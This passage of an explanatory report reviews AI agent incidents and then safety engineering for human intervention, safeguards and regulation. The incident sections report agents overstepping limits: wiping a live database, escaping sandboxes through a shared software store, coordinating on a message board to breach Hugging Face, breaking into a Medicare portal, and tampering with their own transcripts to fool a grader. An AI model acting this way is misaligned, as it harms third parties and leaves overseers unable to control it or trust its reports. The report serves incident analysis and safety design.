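An accident in July 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell these errors apart. Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account on the social network X, he had told the agent to change nothing without permission. Its intended target was the app's code, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin found the loss himself. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back.

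When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked at some empty query results and broken his instruction. This is weak evidence, because a language model will produce a plausible reason for its behaviour whether or not that reason was the cause. The set-up is more informative. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, so a command that is routine during development destroyed live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development and live databases automatically. This separation would have saved the records whether the agent had confused the databases or ignored the instruction.

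### Exercises that reached real companies

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents in which the main error was mistaking a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

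| Model | Intended target | What it affected | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A made-up company whose name matched a real web address | The real company's credentials and several hundred rows of its live data | Wrote that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Another made-up company | 15 real systems that ran its malicious software package, and further systems at a security firm | Wrote that it must still be in a simulation, and continued |
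| An internal research model | A fictional target that it could not reach | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | Wrote that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run it wrote that publishing there would be wrong on the real internet, but it then took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that its surroundings were staged. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried several ways of raising money for a phone number before it found an email provider it could use. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. The package reached the security firm, which the model had never come across, because the firm's scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner installed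 this one in the hour or so before PyPI's own defences removed it.

The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic did not find any of the three until 23 and 24 July, when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs after hearing about the attack on Hugging Face. It sent notifications on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate does not measure how likely a model is to attack a real company when it gets the opportunity, because most of the other runs may never have come across a real system that looked like part of the exercise. Anthropic does not say how many did.

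Opus 4.7's behaviour is the hardest to call a mistake. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the company was real, but it never stopped because of this. Anthropic concludes that the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's description of the incident reports that reasoning in only two runs. The other two look more like cases where the model knew it was overreaching.

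### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. Each agent was meant to attack a single program. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, without internet access or any permitted way to contact one another. The two detailed accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second with a researcher from Redwood Research.

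The sandboxes were connected to an internal store of software that agents could install, and the store was connected to the internet. Agents that were meant to work alone found that they could leave messages for one another in the store and send requests through it to the internet. The store would have looked harmless on a diagram of the intended connections.

Many of these agents had an impossible task. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

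The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to fool the grader. In STPA terms, their process model was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

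METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they mainly hoped to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. Along the way, they took over a workspace belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

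Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. At that point it did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own network on 19 July, and a day later staff connected that activity with Hugging Face. Most of the attack had ended before Hugging Face cut off access. A large share of the agents had stopped simultaneously early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and no one is known to have intervened.

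OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. The first message on an improvised board dates from 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams saw such messages and forbidden internet access later that month. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the software store. Security staff repaired and rebuilt it, inadvertently erasing the messages, but the people in charge of the repair did not know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI later found that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running on these tests.

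The agents' written reasoning suggests that the attack was not a misunderstanding. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and carried on to pursue its goal. Another hesitated to harm real infrastructure, then continued after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused and left the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, and METR concludes that they did so despite recognising that the attack was out of scope and unethical.

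In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents also tampered with the record, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated grader rather than human readers. Still, investigators who rely on transcripts have to consider that subtler alterations may have gone unnoticed.

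METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the attackers. METR could not rule out that the model's account was misleading. The quoted passages come directly from the transcripts, so the main doubt is how typical they are.

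### A question about medical spending

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia, as part of an internal test that was not a hacking exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

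The intended target was public information, but the agent also retrieved non-public material, which ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes as aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and the portal does not hold individual data.

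The Australian government's systems missed the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to checking the facts. It emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, where staff read the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, asked investigators to find out why government systems had not detected the breach.

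On 24 July, before the government knew of the intrusion, its cyber security agency published advice on agents. ASD (2026) recommends explicit limits on what an agent may plan and do, live monitoring, and a way to interrupt it. These measures are for organisations that run agents, and Services Australia was not running one. It became a reachable target because its portal was on the internet and had a flaw.

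### What agents do with targets outside their task

Testers can estimate how often agents stray by giving many of them the same task and the same opportunity to stray. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this in two settings, one of them unintentionally.

In July 2026 AISI set agents a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately gave them internet access. Its staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts can't be used to compare the two models' rates, because one run can contain several actions and the models may have had different numbers of runs.

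AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had not explicitly forbidden outside targets. It knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It also could not say with confidence when the agents had understood that their actions were real.

AISI ran its later tests entirely in simulation, so the agents could not affect anything outside. The tests measured how often an agent, unprompted, completed a supply-chain attack against a target outside its task. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the Astra runs, AISI had turned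 off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking.

It would be easy to read this as Astra being almost five times as willing to attack. But the rate combines willingness with skill:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models had tried in 40% of runs, Astra would have needed to succeed in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16% to produce these figures. Astra is a much more capable hacker than Sol, so skill could account for a good part of the difference. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket's summary of independent tests that OpenAI published with the model, describes a stronger sign of disposition. Astra sometimes asked for permission, which means it had at least identified a point where a person ought to decide, and then continued without receiving approval.

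All these targets were computers and data. In October 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton reported a laboratory test in which AI agents reached industrial equipment and moved it. People gave approvals during the test, so it is evidence of what agents can do with human consent, not of what they would do unasked. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and has a commercial interest in an alarming result. The test still matters because an agent that can issue a plant's ordinary commands can target its valves and motors, with the delays and physical consequences they involve.

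### Configuration errors or a disposition?

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the match between a model's behaviour and what people want from it. The models had instructions to attack, had been told, falsely, that nothing was real, and had an internet connection left open by mistake. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had also reached the public internet through a misconfigured test at Irregular. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar point about AISI's July tests, calling it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets with internet access on and the safeguards off.

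His remark partly supports the opposite view. The result is unsurprising only if these models, given a hacking task and no restraints, tend to attack whatever they can reach, and that tendency is a disposition. It could just be a habit of persisting with a task through barriers that would make a careful person stop, without any malice or secret aim.

Changing one factor while keeping the other constant is a better way to weigh the two explanations. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the public ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. Configuration therefore matters a great deal, but it may not be enough when agents run in large numbers. If the rate fell from one agent in 10 to one in 1,000, a batch of 20,000 agents would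 still include about 20 that broke out.

Results are less certain when the configuration stays the same and the model changes. Anthropic's latest model stopped where two older ones had continued, but each faced a different exercise, and Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases. The agents on the message board allow a closer comparison because they were mostly copies of one model in the same test. A few refused while hundreds joined in, which suggests that what an agent happens to read, such as a message from another agent saying "GO", can determine whether it takes part.

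The configuration explanation fits Mythos 5 best, since nearly everything the model had been told pointed to a simulation. It fits the Hugging Face case much less well, because OpenAI had not left the sandboxes open by mistake and the agents got out by exploiting unknown flaws. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and suggested that the agents might not have regarded their work as cheating. The reasoning that METR published a month later contradicts that suggestion. METR also found agents that risked failing their own test to gather information for the others, which is hard to describe as simply completing a task.

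Hugging Face was not the only case. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an outside wiki and used it to exchange tips on how to cheat on tests, which OpenAI classified as misalignment. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

OpenAI's account of the training also makes the two explanations less distinct. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of their tools and passed messages they were not supposed to send. OpenAI says the training reinforced the probing. In other words, tasks with exploitable gaps rewarded the model for exploiting them, and it later did the same to another company. A configuration error during training can become a disposition that the model carries into every later configuration,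 even one with no errors.

For these reasons, configuration seems to explain most of how the agents reached their targets in the misconfigured exercises, while disposition seems to explain much of what they did at Hugging Face. The Medicare case would be the most useful to examine next, because a request for spending figures doesn't ask the agent to attack anything. The agent's written reasoning should show whether it understood the failed attempt at the first institute as a refusal or as another search that returned nothing.

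## How much time people have, and what safeguards can stand in between

Whether an agent misbehaves because of its configuration or its disposition, the damage depends partly on how soon somebody stops it. OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion 54 days after it happened, too late to stop it. Knight Capital's engineers knew trading was going wrong as it happened, but they misread the cause and increased the losses. People need time to diagnose and correct a fault as well as to notice it.

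### A test for whether people can step in

Williams and Yampolskiy use four indicators to judge whether people can intervene before a malfunction becomes an accident.

| Indicator | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | How long the AI takes to have a significant effect on the target | Seconds, minutes, hours and so on |
| Observability | How easily people can see the state of the system | 0 (a black box) to 5 |
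| Human attention | How often somebody checks the system when nothing seems wrong | Checks per day, or the gap between checks |
| Correctability | How easily an operator can deal with a failure | 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) |

Their robot vacuum has a delay of seconds, scores 3 for observability and 5 for correctability, and gets a check every few weeks. These scores alone do not show whether someone will be able to intervene in time. The owner can easily switch such a robot off, but that did not protect a woman who was asleep when one reached her hair.

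Converting the indicators into times gives a single test. People can prevent the harm if

time to detect + time to decide + time to correct < time to effect

The time to effect is the time between a faulty output and unacceptable harm. Observability and attention determine how long detection takes, and correctability determines how long correction takes. Williams and Yampolskiy have no separate indicator for deciding what to do, the step where Knight's engineers went wrong.

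The next table applies the test to three cases, using invented round numbers. The trading firm can survive a loss of $10 million and is losing $2 million a minute, so it has five minutes.

| | Tank in a slow plant | Car | Trading system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The AI sets the heating too high | The software steers towards the kerb | The program sends wrong orders |
| Time to effect | 60 minutes | 2 seconds | 5 minutes |
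| Time to detect | 15 minutes | 1 second | 2 minutes |
| Time to decide | 10 minutes | 1 second | 10 minutes |
| Time to correct | 20 minutes | 1 second | 1 minute |
| Total | 45 minutes | 3 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Result | 15 minutes to spare | 1 second too late | 8 minutes too late |

The plant passes because an operator looks at the tank every 15 minutes. If the company gives that operator three more tanks to watch and the checks become hourly, detection can take up to 60 minutes and the total rises to 90. The plant then fails the test, although nobody has changed the tank, the valve or the AI.

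In the car, even instant detection would leave the driver no time to spare, so only an automatic response can be relied on. The trading firm's main problem is the ten minutes its staff spend working out what has happened. The firm can avoid this delay by deciding in advance to halt the program after a loss of $4 million. That rule takes effect after two minutes and the halt takes one more, so the total time falls to three minutes.

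Average response times can mislead. If the plant's staff need 45 minutes on average but 70 minutes one time in ten, they will be too late for one fault in ten.

Faster detection can also slow decisions if it brings many false alarms. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a detector checks a process every hour and never misses a fault, but gives a false alarm in 1% of the hours without a fault. If a real fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, the operator gets about ten false alarms for each real one. An operator who has learned this will double-check before stopping production, which uses up some of the time the detector saved. Wrong explanations waste time too. Williams and Yampolskiy recall that two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings at Three Mile Island, which confused the operators. They think an AI that reports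 only that something has broken is easier to fix than one that gives misleading details.

AI agents can leave people very little time to intervene before an output takes effect. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study a generic AI company whose agents write and change its code. They define loss of control as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. One of their concerns is monitoring that runs 30 minutes behind the agents. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 180 in that time, so a correct order to stop could come too late. Because they reconstructed the company from public documents, their analysis shows what to ask a real company but doesn't measure how well any company monitors its agents.

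Williams and Yampolskiy recommend adding an oversight component or a monitoring protocol when the delay is very small and people see little or seldom look, unless the effects are trivial. Under the timing test, if the harm takes seconds, the monitor must also be able to stop the action itself, because alerting a person shortens only the time to detect the problem, not the time the person needs to respond.

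### The operator who rarely operates

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why the times in such a test tend to grow after a plant is automated. Designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they can't automate. One of these is taking over when the automatic system fails. This is harder than ordinary control because something has usually gone wrong with the process and the operator has had less practice.

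Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Bainbridge notes that physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how strongly to act and when. An operator who has watched a screen for years may therefore react like a beginner. Someone who responds too strongly to a slow tank produces the same swings as a controller whose gain K is too large, and then has to work out whether a fault or their own actions caused them.

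Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who is interrupted at other work by an alarm has no such preparation. If the operator in the tank example needed 20 extra minutes to understand the situation, they would be five minutes too late instead of having 15 minutes to spare.

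Watching the automatic system does not keep people ready either. Bainbridge cites studies in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

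A good controller can hide the first signs of trouble. If a cooling pipe is slowly clogging, the controller opens the valve a little further each day and the temperature stays on target. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to climb, and an operator who watched only the temperature has had no warning. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements of this kind and "fail obviously". For a learned controller, this means displaying and checking its commands as well as their results.

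Her advice on taking over depends on how much time there is. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If the process can wait several minutes, a person can diagnose the problem and shut it down by hand. If a failure takes only seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and if none is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. When the time available is between seconds and several minutes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

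To preserve these skills, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies too. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. She also warns that later generations of operators will lack the skills of those who had run a plant by hand, which may happen with the ENEOS column.

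Her paper is mainly an argument built on earlier research and does not measure how quickly skill disappears, but it remains relevant. CISA and its partners warn of the same loss of manual skill, and suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and procedures. Engineers often treat the variability of human behaviour as a problem to eliminate, but their own solutions would seldom work without people who adapt them to circumstances. This matters for training operators to work with AI, because someone who has learned only to follow a checklist will be of little help in a situation it doesn't cover.

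### What each safeguard stops and lets through

A safeguard can help people respond in time by giving them longer, or by doing some of the detecting, deciding or correcting for them. It can also limit how much harm is possible.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on a command's size or rate | Extreme values and sudden jumps | Harmful commands within the bounds |
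| Independent interlock | A dangerous state that its sensors can detect | Dangers it does not measure, and faults in parts it shares with the controller |
| Narrow permissions | Actions on things the task does not need | Misuse of things the task does need, and escape through a security flaw |
| Staged release | Faults that appear early and often | Rare faults, slow harm and effects that need a large number of users |
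| Deliberate delay | Mistakes that somebody notices during the wait | Mistakes that nobody looks for, and harm caused by waiting |
| Pre-trade limits and market halts | One firm's runaway orders, or a chain of rapid selling | Many similar orders that are each within the limits, and selling that resumes after the halt |
| Non-AI fallback | The loss of the AI, or bad behaviour that somebody has detected | Undetected faults, and emergencies the fallback can no longer handle |

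*Bounds.* A limit on size would have stopped the Swedish freezers from accepting 50 degrees, while a limit on rate gives people time. If danger begins 6 degrees above normal and the AI may raise the temperature setpoint by only 1 degree every ten minutes, it needs an hour to set a dangerous temperature. The same limit would also slow a correction, so engineers may want to allow faster changes in the safe direction. This works for a freezer, where colder is nearly always safer. It works less well for the reactor, because extra cooling is safe late in the reaction but can let unreacted chemicals build up at the start.

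*Interlocks.* An interlock's value depends on how separate it is from the controller. Suppose a controller gives a dangerous command once a year and its interlock fails one time in 100. Accidents then happen about once a century. But if both rely on the same thermometer, and it gets stuck at a low reading once in ten years, the controller overheats the vessel and the interlock doesn't trip. Accidents now happen about once in nine years. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component. Giving the interlock its own thermometer would prevent far more accidents than making its software more reliable.

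*Permissions.* CISA and its partners prefer that a plant push data out to a separate AI system, without giving that system lasting access to the plant's network. Such an AI can't open a valve, even if an intruder takes it over, though its advice can still lead an operator to open one. Permissions also tend to widen over time, and a reviewer may approve each exception on its merits without examining their combined effect. Carlucci and colleagues found that public descriptions of AI companies' controls cover the mechanisms that enforce rules, such as lists of allowed commands, but not who writes the rules. They also identify somebody who can expand an AI's deployment, but nobody with the authority to narrow it.

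*Staged release.* The guidance recommends starting on test equipment, then moving to realistic equipment that is not in production, and only then to the working plant. At any stage, a trial of 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 uses. More trials with one vehicle would not have revealed the problem in the San Francisco blackout, because it arose only when many Waymo cars sent requests for help at once.

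Delay is most useful before a single action that is hard to reverse. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, PyPI's defences removed it after about an hour, so anyone who waited a day before installing new packages would have avoided it. Inside a feedback loop, delay can cause instability. The tank controller with K = 0.1 was stable with a delay of 10 minutes because Kd was 1.0, below the limit of 1.57. If a manager holds every command for six more minutes so that somebody can check it, Kd rises to 1.6 and the temperature swings grow.

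*Limits and halts in markets.* A pre-trade limit checks each order before it reaches the exchange. Knight bought or sold about $6.65 billion of unwanted shares in 45 minutes, so at a steady pace a limit of $100 million would have stopped it in about 40 seconds. Such limits don't help when 100 firms each send an acceptable order in the same direction. A halt stops every firm's trading at once, either in one product or across a whole market. During the flash crash, for example, trading in E-minis paused for five seconds. But a halt only gives traders time to think, and they may still decide badly. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after the halts had closed the market early on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them from selling.

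*Fallbacks.* Williams and Yampolskiy recommend maintaining a non-AI backup whenever an AI system's errors are hard to correct and the system can't be taken offline. They describe an AI-controlled helicopter that switched to a simple hovering program if it flew too low or too fast. A fallback needs a clear trigger and a safe state to go to, which the Cruise car lacked when the woman was underneath it. CISA and its partners advise plants to set thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system. If a person takes over, the thresholds should leave enough time for someone who is out of practice.

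### Guidance for plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and their partners has four principles. Operators should understand AI, including its risks and how to develop it securely; consider whether it suits the plant at all; set up governance and testing; and build oversight and fail-safes into any system that uses AI. The National Security Agency, one of the partners, puts the second principle more bluntly in its summary, advising operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

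An example in the guidance shows how an operator might make that judgement. A fictional company wants an AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before approving it, the company sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. The stated risk is that staff replace equipment too early. This use easily passes the timing test because there is a month's warning and a person schedules the work, but a system that adjusts the generator's speed would need a different analysis.

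The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of the plant, and they treat AI as another tool that people must answer for. They advise recording who is responsible for what, so that the plant's operator, the AI's developer and the equipment supplier do not each assume that another is watching. They also advise buyers to ask suppliers where their products contain AI and under what conditions the operator can switch it off.

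The guidance is firmest on large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. This does not rule out other uses in a plant. A model that drafts a maintenance report from exported data is not making a safety decision, but it is in effect making one if an engineer skips an inspection because the report says the pump is fine.

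The agencies want an AI to be able to fail without disrupting critical operations, with control reverting to conventional automation or to people. Plants should add the AI's new ways of failing to their safety procedures and emergency plans, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing it. They should also keep records that distinguish the AI's commands from those of staff and other machines, so that after an accident investigators can tell who or what moved a valve.

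The advice on human approval is harder to apply. The agencies want plants to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, but they also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, in which case a person in the loop may be too slow. They suggest safety thresholds and alternative sensors, which partly address this, but the guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how much time an operator needs or when automatic protection should replace approval. The agencies note that most AI standards concern ordinary computer networks and that AI may not meet the safety certifications plants require, so operators who want firm numbers will have to work them out themselves.

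### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act, which is binding, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. It describes safety components as parts that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. An AI that shuts off a pump when pressure is high fits this description, but it is less clear whether the description covers an AI that runs the pump all day.

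The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, and document the system. It must design the system to keep logs and to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Human overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

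These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They now apply to these infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028.

The Act requires oversight that suits the risks and the system's autonomy, but it sets no minimum time for a person to act. A stop button is little use if a system can cause harm in two seconds, so protection depends heavily on how strictly regulators interpret the oversight requirement. Providers of infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance. To check whether oversight is real, a regulator could ask a provider for the four times in the test and the evidence for them.

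### Can a safeguard cause accidents?

A company that followed all this advice would add limits, interlocks, monitors, logs and a fallback to its plant. Perrow would object that every addition makes the system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

An invented example shows when this objection holds. Suppose a plant without safeguards would have 10 accidents in 1,000 years. Suppose also that each safeguard prevents 90% of the original accidents that get past the others, but causes some new accidents that no other safeguard catches.

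| Number of safeguards | Accidents if each safeguard causes 2 | Accidents if each safeguard causes 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One | 3 | 1.2 |
| Two | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Three | 6.0 | 0.6 |

The first safeguard is worth having in both columns. The second helps only if it causes few accidents of its own. The third makes matters worse in both columns because it has almost no accidents left to prevent. Perrow's objection is therefore stronger against adding another layer to a plant that already has several than against adding a first interlock to a plant that has none.

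Safeguards also differ in how much complexity they add, and the simpler measures that Dulac and colleagues prefer to backups can reduce it. A plant that replaces a dangerous chemical with a harmless one no longer needs an alarm for leaks of the old one. Similarly, taking away an agent's access to a database removes a connection that could fail. Designers can also limit an accident's effects without foreseeing every cause, just as ships carry lifeboats even though nobody can list all the ways a ship might sink.

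Researchers in high-reliability theory studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including American air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and looked for habits they shared. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists several, including backup channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to the danger, constant training, and learning from near misses. On this view, an organisation can escape Perrow's conflict between central and local control because shared goals and a shared safety culture let the people at the top trust those near the equipment to decide.

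Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, as Perrow also noted, and they divide the sky into sectors and restrict how aircraft pass between them. That makes the system loosely coupled, so its good record fits Perrow's theory. The carriers were operating in peacetime, when they could delay flights in bad weather, and their accident rate was still relatively high. The researchers also described organisations that knew almost everything technical about their work. NASA's Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved potential problems, in a programme with just over 4,000 critical components.

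AI systems resemble the Shuttle more than air traffic control in this respect, since their developers can't fully explain what a model has learned. High-reliability habits may still help, but their record in well-understood systems is weak evidence that they will be enough for AI. Even in well-understood work, backup checks can help less than expected. *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals* (Tamuz and Harrison, 2006) applies both theories to five hospital practices, including double-checking medicines. A second nurse can catch the first one's error, but each may take less care because the other is there.

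In 2009, Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how an organisation changes over time. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise it, Shrivastava and colleagues start from the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of safety is a slice with holes that move around. Sooner or later the holes line up and an accident gets through. They argue that this inevitability does not matter in practice if the holes would take longer to line up than the system will be in use.

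They explain real accidents by *practical drift*, the slow movement of daily work away from written procedure. At first, staff follow the rules and high-reliability theory describes the organisation well. After years without an accident, they become complacent and skip steps to save time. Teams then depend less on one another's procedures, so the work becomes loosely coupled and small faults cause little trouble. When an emergency or a special operation suddenly requires everyone to work closely together again, each team has its own way of doing things and nobody understands the whole, so the kind of accident Perrow described can follow.

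Perrow rejected this. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), the reply to his criticism, he saw complexity and coupling as properties of the system that do not depend on how long it has been running. He also thought such accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices, and that misuse of power by managers could explain some accidents.

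The disagreement is partly about which system to study. A plant's pipes and valves may stay the same for decades, as Perrow's argument assumes, but the way people work with them changes. With AI the equipment changes too, because developers retrain models and agents gain new permissions. Time therefore seems more relevant to AI than to the plants Perrow had in mind.

The point about practical inevitability is weaker for AI, though, because companies can copy a system many times. If one plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a system accident each year, it has a 0.4% chance of one in 40 years. If 1,000 plants run the same design with the same risk, they would have about four accidents on average in that time, and a 98% chance of at least one. A regulator responsible for all the plants would therefore see reason to worry even if no single owner saw much.

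There is some support for drift in AI companies, but little of it comes from measurement. Carlucci and colleagues' analysis suggests that everyday variations in work can gradually weaken safeguards and make them less independent of each other. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) draw on the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to argue that a company can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. These cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how many organisations drifted in the same way without one.

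A plant can hold unannounced drills to measure whether its staff have become slower to respond. Staff who needed 45 minutes to correct an overheating tank when the AI was new may need 70 after five years without an incident. The owner would then learn, before a real fault occurs, that the plant no longer passes the test.

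## Whether limiting connections limits the damage

If the staff of one plant fail to stop an accident in time, the size of the loss depends on what else fails. A local failure can grow into a catastrophe through a cascade, in which one failure causes others and those cause more. A catastrophe can also come from a common-mode failure, in which a fault shared by many sites makes them fail at once. Cutting the connections between sites works well against cascades but may do nothing about a shared fault.

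### How one failure causes others

Let r be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One failure then leads to r others, those lead to r² more, and so on:

expected total = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is below 1

If each failure causes r more on average, a single initial failure leads to an expected total of 2 failures when r = 0.5 and 10 when r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected total is limited only by the number of things left to fail. The same calculation applies to funds that sell because prices have fallen.

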